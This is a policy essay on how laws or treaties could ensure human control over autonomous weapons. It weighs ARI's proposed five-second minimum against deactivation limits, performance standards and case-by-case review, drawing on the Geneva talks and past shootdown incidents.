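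The dispute was largely over the verb in the mandate. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained that it agreed on "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, most countries supported a binding agreement, while the US and Russia opposed one. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October.

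A group asked to "develop" an instrument, rather than "negotiate" a treaty, does not have to decide which words bind governments. It can spend two years improving a clause on deactivation and then recommend that states follow it voluntarily. Since the group works by consensus, a state that dislikes a strict clause can also block its adoption at the end.

Even so, the group could do useful technical work in the meantime. In September, the US proposed smaller subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. France wanted more work on tests and on the review of modified weapons. A subgroup could compare how armed forces measure response times, or agree on when to start timing an attack, without asking any state to reveal its own crews' response times. South Africa and Switzerland doubted the value of more discussion without negotiations, and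 Panama suggested cutting the meetings to five days a year if nothing changed. Their frustration is understandable after ten years, but governments can't write a testable time limit into a treaty until they agree on what it measures.

### How long a weapon operates and how fast it attacks

A duration limit reduces the number of mistakes a weapon has the opportunity to make. Time to intervene reduces the share of those mistakes that end in harm. Suppose a munition searches an area through which c civilian vehicles pass each hour, for t hours. It misidentifies a share m of them, and nobody stops a share u of the resulting attacks. If the munition could attack repeatedly, the expected number of wrongful attacks would be

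c × t × m × u

A duration limit lowers t, the search time, and a longer intervention window can lower u, the share of errors the operator fails to stop. With ten vehicles an hour, a misidentification rate of 2% and a one-hour search, the munition selects 0.2 civilian vehicles on average. If the munition strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, u is 1 and the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.2. If the operator has enough time and wrongly accepts 30% of the errors, as in the earlier risk example, the expected number falls to 0.06. A commander could get the same result without any intervention by cutting the search to 18 minutes.

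So a duration limit can in principle make up for a short intervention window, but only by making the search much shorter. For any vehicle that the munition meets in those 18 minutes, the chance that someone stops a mistaken attack is still zero.

Shorter searches help more if the surroundings change after launch. Suppose the road is empty when the commander last sees it, and traffic then grows steadily to ten vehicles an hour over the next hour. Five vehicles pass during that hour, but only 1.25 of them in the first 30 minutes, so halving the duration removes three-quarters of the danger. This is the best argument for duration limits on weapons that search places with moving civilians, and it applies whether or not the weapon has a link.

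Rules can also limit the number of engagements. If a munition needs new human input after each attack, a faulty target profile can lead it to destroy one bus but not several. The operator may notice the first mistake and refuse to authorise a second attack. Such a limit would not have prevented the second missile launches at a civilian aircraft over Tehran in 2020 and at friendly aircraft over the Red Sea in 2024, because people ordered those shots.

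Renewals can undermine all these limits. If the operator can extend a one-hour search by pressing a button, and the search has made no errors for the past 20 hours, the operator will probably press it without looking. After a day, the weapon has complied with a one-hour limit 24 times, but nobody may have checked the area since the first hour. A better design would show the operator current images of the area before accepting a renewal, and end the search if it had no current images.

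The reverse problem arises when a weapon leaves plenty of time to intervene but may operate indefinitely. An operator with 20 seconds to intervene can stop a wrong attack only if they are watching the screen, and after 12 hours they may be asleep or looking at something else. Limiting the weapon's operation to the length of one shift makes it more likely that someone can intervene in time.

The deactivation clause could reflect this difference without specifying a number of seconds. It could require every weapon to deactivate itself when its permitted search ends. It could also require that a stop command take effect before each attack's point of no return if the weapon's users rely on an operator to prevent mistakes. A torpedo would have to meet only the first requirement, while a supervised munition that struck three seconds after selecting a bus would fail the second, however short its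 search.

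## Whether the law should fix a minimum number of seconds

The drafts in Geneva contain no number of seconds, but a US advocacy group has asked Congress to put one into law. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a report by its analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposing at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The proposal does not require evidence that operators use this time to catch mistakes.

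### The five-second proposal

US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying how much is appropriate. ARI objects that an operator can meet this standard after only glancing at a recommendation. In Viteznik's example, an intelligence officer on a destroyer sees a fast attack craft on her screen with a confidence score of 94%. She has time to read the score, but not to ask whether the radio signal that the software matched to the boat really comes from it, or whether the software was ever trained on that type of hull. She approves the strike, and the system logs her approval.

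Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) derives the five-second minimum from the driving and rifle experiments described earlier. Five is the midpoint of the three and seven seconds that ARI takes from the driving experiment, but the experiment supports those two figures only weakly. ARI also sets a ceiling of about ten seconds, beyond which it sees real drawbacks to waiting. The ceiling has no support, because ten seconds in the rifle experiment was the age of the map data, not how long volunteers had to wait.

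Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission requires it, but ARI wants them to notify Congress, which already receives such notices about cyber operations and covert action. The rule would apply by default to attacks on people and on "platforms", such as vehicles, ships and aircraft. It would not apply to active protection systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which take only milliseconds to destroy rockets aimed at a tank, or to guns that shoot down artillery shells and other incoming munitions.

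ARI expects the minimum to make human approval the normal way of using these weapons. A delay alone wouldn't achieve this, because a weapon could announce a target, wait five seconds and fire unless somebody objected. The law would also have to require the weapon to hold its fire if nobody answers.

### What an operator could do in five seconds

Five seconds would not help the officer on the destroyer much. She might notice that the boat is heading away from the fleet, but she could hardly trace the radio signal or find out what data the software was trained on. If the display and the command link each took a second, she would have three seconds left, which ARI itself considers the minimum for understanding anything. A better rule would start the clock when the recommendation appears on the screen and stop it at the last moment when she can enter a command that would still take effect.

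The proposal also needs a rule for simultaneous recommendations. If ten arrive together and each waits five seconds, the weapon meets the minimum for every target, but a single operator has an average of half a second to review each one. More time does not guarantee an adequate review either. An Israeli officer described reviews in Gaza that took 20 seconds, four times the proposed minimum.

The Patriot crew's downing of the British Tornado in 2003 is a difficult case for the proposed five-second minimum, although ARI uses it to argue for a minimum. By ARI's account, the crew had up to ten seconds and still shot the aircraft down. The British inquiry gives a more credible figure of about a minute, 12 times the proposed minimum. ARI also writes that operators with ten seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it in time, which would make five seconds too short as well.

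ARI replies that the minimum "doesn't fix that problem, but it can make a fix possible". It calls time necessary but insufficient, and says operators also need training, displays that explain the machine's recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. Commanders could also require longer windows, for example where there are many civilians. The reply is fair, since no amount of training helps an operator who has half a second. But it only supports having some minimum, and would justify eight or 15 seconds just as well as five. Manufacturers may also treat five seconds as the target and design no systems that give operators longer.

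ARI's other recommendation might prevent more mistakes. Before the government awards a contract, the manufacturer would have to document the software's training data, its known failures and the uses for which it is unsuitable. ARI gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis system. Maven had been trained on images of the Middle East and was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until it received new training images. An operator could not have discovered this from the screen, whether they had five seconds or 50. If the documentation had listed Ukraine as an untested environment, the commander would have known of the risk before anyone switched the system on.

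### The exclusion depends on the label that was wrong

The five-second minimum would probably not have applied to the Tornado anyway, because the display showed an incoming missile and the rule excludes incoming missiles. The same is true of the US Navy jets that crews mistook for missiles over Iraq in 2003 and over the Red Sea in 2024. The exclusion depends on how the target is classified, so a crew that mistakes an aircraft for a missile also loses the delay meant to help it find the error.

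The crew of the Vincennes thought the airliner was a fighter. The minimum would have applied there, but the captain already had more than three minutes. CNAS, in the report that ARI cites, attributes the Patriot cases to "a complex mix of human and machine failures", and a delay addresses only some of those failures.

The exclusion makes much more sense for Trophy than for Patriot. A rocket-propelled grenade approaching a tank is too small and too close to be an airliner. Patriot and Aegis shoot at both missiles and aircraft, which can look alike on radar. Congress could therefore limit the exclusion to weapons whose targets nobody could confuse with a crewed aircraft. It would also have to decide how to treat explosive drones, which are both aircraft and munitions.

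A House bill of July 2026, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would instead require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of these weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For the first five years, commanders would also have to use a non-AI source to verify AI-generated targets. That check comes closer to what the crews in the shootdowns lacked, because several had wrong information and nothing independent to compare it with.

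But the bill exempts missile defence systems altogether. Patriot would presumably be exempt even when it fires at something it has correctly identified as an aircraft, a case ARI's minimum would cover. The legal standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. ARI finds that phrase too vague.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has also made a weaker request than its own minimum number of seconds. In *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*, ARI's president, Carson, together with Steinhauser and Beall (2026), urged the armed services committees to use the annual defence bill to keep "humans in control of lethal decisions". According to ARI's *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons*, the Senate's draft of the bill strengthens human oversight and the House's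 does not.

### Whether a rival would gain from the delay

ARI accepts that a five-second delay would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian weapons that fire at machine speed. Its main answer is that the minimum covers only engagements that are not time-critical. This is convincing for an attack on a parked missile launcher that analysts have been watching for an hour, because waiting five more seconds would make almost no difference.

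The case for a fixed minimum is less convincing when the target can shoot back. Suppose two armoured robots detect each other at the same moment. If one fires after a second and the other waits for five, the one that waits will probably lose. The exclusions don't apply, because its target is a vehicle and not a munition in flight, so only a commander's waiver would let it fire sooner. Similarly, a ship that has to wait five seconds before firing at an aircraft approaching at 300 m/s would have to detect it 1.5 km further away than if it could fire at once.

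ARI does not define "time-critical", and commanders could apply the term to most combat. The minimum would then mainly cover planned strikes, where people usually have more than five seconds already. If Congress defined the term narrowly, US forces would lose some duels. Waivers would also be most common in fast and intense fighting, where ARI expects automation bias to be worst. Congress could at least require each waiver to name the weapon and the area, expire after a set period, and end with a report on how many attacks took place under it.

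ARI also argues that delays are nothing new. It says US systems already have to wait for data when there is too little computing power near the front, and Aegis and Patriot leave their supervisors "low single-digit seconds" to intervene. But the wait for data doesn't help operators, because it comes before the recommendation appears. The time on Aegis and Patriot may be less than five seconds, so they are a precedent for some delay but not necessarily for the proposed one.

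A better answer to the objection is that speed has its own risks. ARI describes experiments in which a few pieces of tape made image-recognition software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. An enemy who learned to trigger a weapon in a similar way could make it waste ammunition or fire at its own side, and a human operator might notice the trick. The slower robot would still lose the duel, but the faster side doesn't always gain from its speed.

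### Alternatives to a fixed number

McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, derives the necessary amount of human control from existing law. The laws of war do not prescribe a particular amount, but they require the people who plan and carry out attacks to take precautions against harming civilians. McFarland concludes that these people must have enough information about the attack and enough influence over the weapon to meet their usual duties. He treats this as risk management. The risks include software that encounters conditions its designers did not prepare it for, and a "runaway failure" that nobody can stop.

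Under this test, a torpedo in an empty stretch of sea might need no stop command, while a munition above a busy road might need one that works within seconds. If an operator needed 12 seconds to recognise a bus, five seconds would not be enough, even if a statute allowed it. But McFarland acknowledges that the required capacity is hard to quantify. An army and its critics could apply the test to the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions.

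Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, propose five levels of control and rules for when each is acceptable.

| Level | What the person does | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| L2 | Chooses among targets that the program suggests | Always |
| L3 | Approves a target that the program has selected | For targets planned in advance, or in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas |
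| L4 | Can veto an attack by the program | For purely defensive systems, such as Phalanx |
| L5 | Sets the goals of the mission beforehand | Not acceptable |

States would have to agree internationally on every exception to the two highest levels. Loitering, machine learning and swarming are reasons to require those levels, because they make a weapon harder to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the British Brimstone missile as evidence that armed forces sometimes reach the same conclusion themselves. An early version searched for targets on its own, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser.

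The levels determine who makes the decision but not how long that person has to make it. An operator who approves a target after half a second still meets L3. The exception for defensive systems has much the same weakness as ARI's exclusion, because a crew defending itself can mistake an aircraft for a missile. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook (2019) adds that defence is hard to define, giving the example of a system that responds to a missile launch by destroying the launcher in enemy territory.

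Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, prefers to judge each weapon on time, geography and discernment, meaning how well it distinguishes targets and their surroundings. A weapon that does badly on one or two of these must do well on the rest. An anti-personnel mine usually fails this test because it stays active indefinitely and can't tell a soldier from a child. An air-to-air missile does well because it flies for a few minutes towards a target that a person has chosen.

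Cook's time runs from the moment nobody can abort or divert the weapon until the last moment it could strike, so it is not the time an operator has to respond. Shorter times are better, which means a gun that fires half a second after selecting a target would score very well even though nobody could have stopped it. Cook partly avoids this problem by treating a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if it is too fast for a person to intervene, but reviewers would need to apply that principle before scoring the gun.

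All these tests leave open whether a person has to act at the last moment. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a hypothetical commander who authorises a weapon to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour, within set boundaries and with abort procedures. It argues that having another person click "approve" in the final second is essential only in some cases. Amoroso and Tamburrini are stricter. They accept prior limits as a substitute for last-second approval only if the area and period are so small that the commander really chooses the target.

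In *Meaningful human command*, S. Kate Devitt proposes an advance control directive that would make such prior decisions more thorough. Commanders, lawyers and technical experts would rehearse the weapon's decisions in simulation, slowing down fast engagements and speeding up slow ones until people could follow them. They would then record what the weapon may and may not do, and the commander would take responsibility for the result. Devitt borrows the idea from medicine, where patients write down their wishes for a time when they can no longer decide. Those documents carry more legal weight if the patient was well informed and discussed them several times.

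A directive can work for weapons too fast for any operator. It could also prevent some foreseeable mistakes, such as by forbidding automatic fire at an object that gives no friendly reply unless the ship's own identification equipment has passed a recent test. That might have helped the crew of the Gettysburg. But Devitt proposes only a method and leaves the specific legal requirements and operational limits to others. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough. Adam Hepworth and colleagues go further in a later paper with the same main title, *Meaningful human command*. They argue that requiring human control assumes a "micro-management approach" and holds back more capable machines.

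Türkiye's position in Geneva is similar. It rejects constant direct control and told the expert group that a weapon may act by itself within limits a person has authorised, for instance to navigate or protect itself (United Nations transcript). A five-second minimum is technically compatible with this, because it concerns only the moments before an attack. But Türkiye also opposes a binding treaty, so it would presumably oppose a legal minimum.

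### A number, a performance standard or a judgement

Congress or a treaty could fix a minimum number of seconds, as ARI proposes. Either could instead set a performance standard, requiring crews to prove in tests that they stop a certain share of wrong attacks, or leave the decision to reviewers who judge each weapon and its use, which is roughly what McFarland and Cook suggest.

| | Fixed number | Performance standard | Case-by-case judgement |
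|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders verify it? | Yes, if they can see the weapon's log | Only with access to many realistic tests | They can check that a review took place, but hardly whether it was right |
| How easily can a force meet it on paper only? | Very easily, by waiting and then approving | Less easily, though it can choose easy tests | Easily, with a well-written memorandum |
| What does it cost militarily? | The same delay everywhere, unless there is a waiver | Expensive tests, and long delays where targets are hard to recognise | Least, but designers don't know what reviewers will accept |

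A minimum number of seconds is by far the easiest rule to verify, because an inspector only has to subtract the time of the recommendation from the time of the shot. Foreign inspectors would rarely see those records, but Amoroso and Tamburrini support an earlier proposal that states keep records of every engagement and hand them over on request if there is good evidence of illegal autonomous operation. A performance standard takes far more work to check. Showing a 99% success rate takes 299 failure-free trials in each important condition, and a force will be reluctant to let outsiders watch because the results reveal how fast its crews are.

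The performance standard is the hardest one to meet on paper without meeting it in practice. Under a five-second minimum, a crew can wait five seconds and approve every target. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* quotes the US delegation in Geneva as saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little if any judgement. Under a performance standard, each wrong target that the crew approves counts as a failure. A force could still make the trials easier to pass by using obvious errors or warning its crews, unless independent testers ran them. Cook admits that states would exploit the grey areas of his own test, but answers that the rule against disproportionate harm to civilians is just as vague and lawyers apply it anyway. However, that rule has also led to persistent disputes about individual attacks.

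A fixed minimum that wastes time when an operator needs two seconds to intervene can still be too short to help when an operator needs 15. A performance standard requires a delay only where it helps, although that delay can be longer than a fixed minimum. The diving munition in the earlier example would have to leave the operator 14 seconds before its point of no return. A reviewer could accept less time if the area were empty of civilians. That is sensible if the information about the area is correct, but outdated information would make it dangerous.

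The best law would probably use tests to set a separate minimum for each weapon, such as the 14 seconds for the munition. Inspectors could check the log against that minimum as easily as against five seconds. Reviewers would still decide exceptions, but they would have to explain why a shorter time was acceptable.

Such tests take years. Until they are finished, a five-second minimum would be reasonable for planned attacks on people and vehicles, where the delay is only a small disadvantage. For Trophy and other weapons that have to fire within milliseconds, neither this minimum nor one based on tests would help, and the law would have to rely on limits that people set beforehand.
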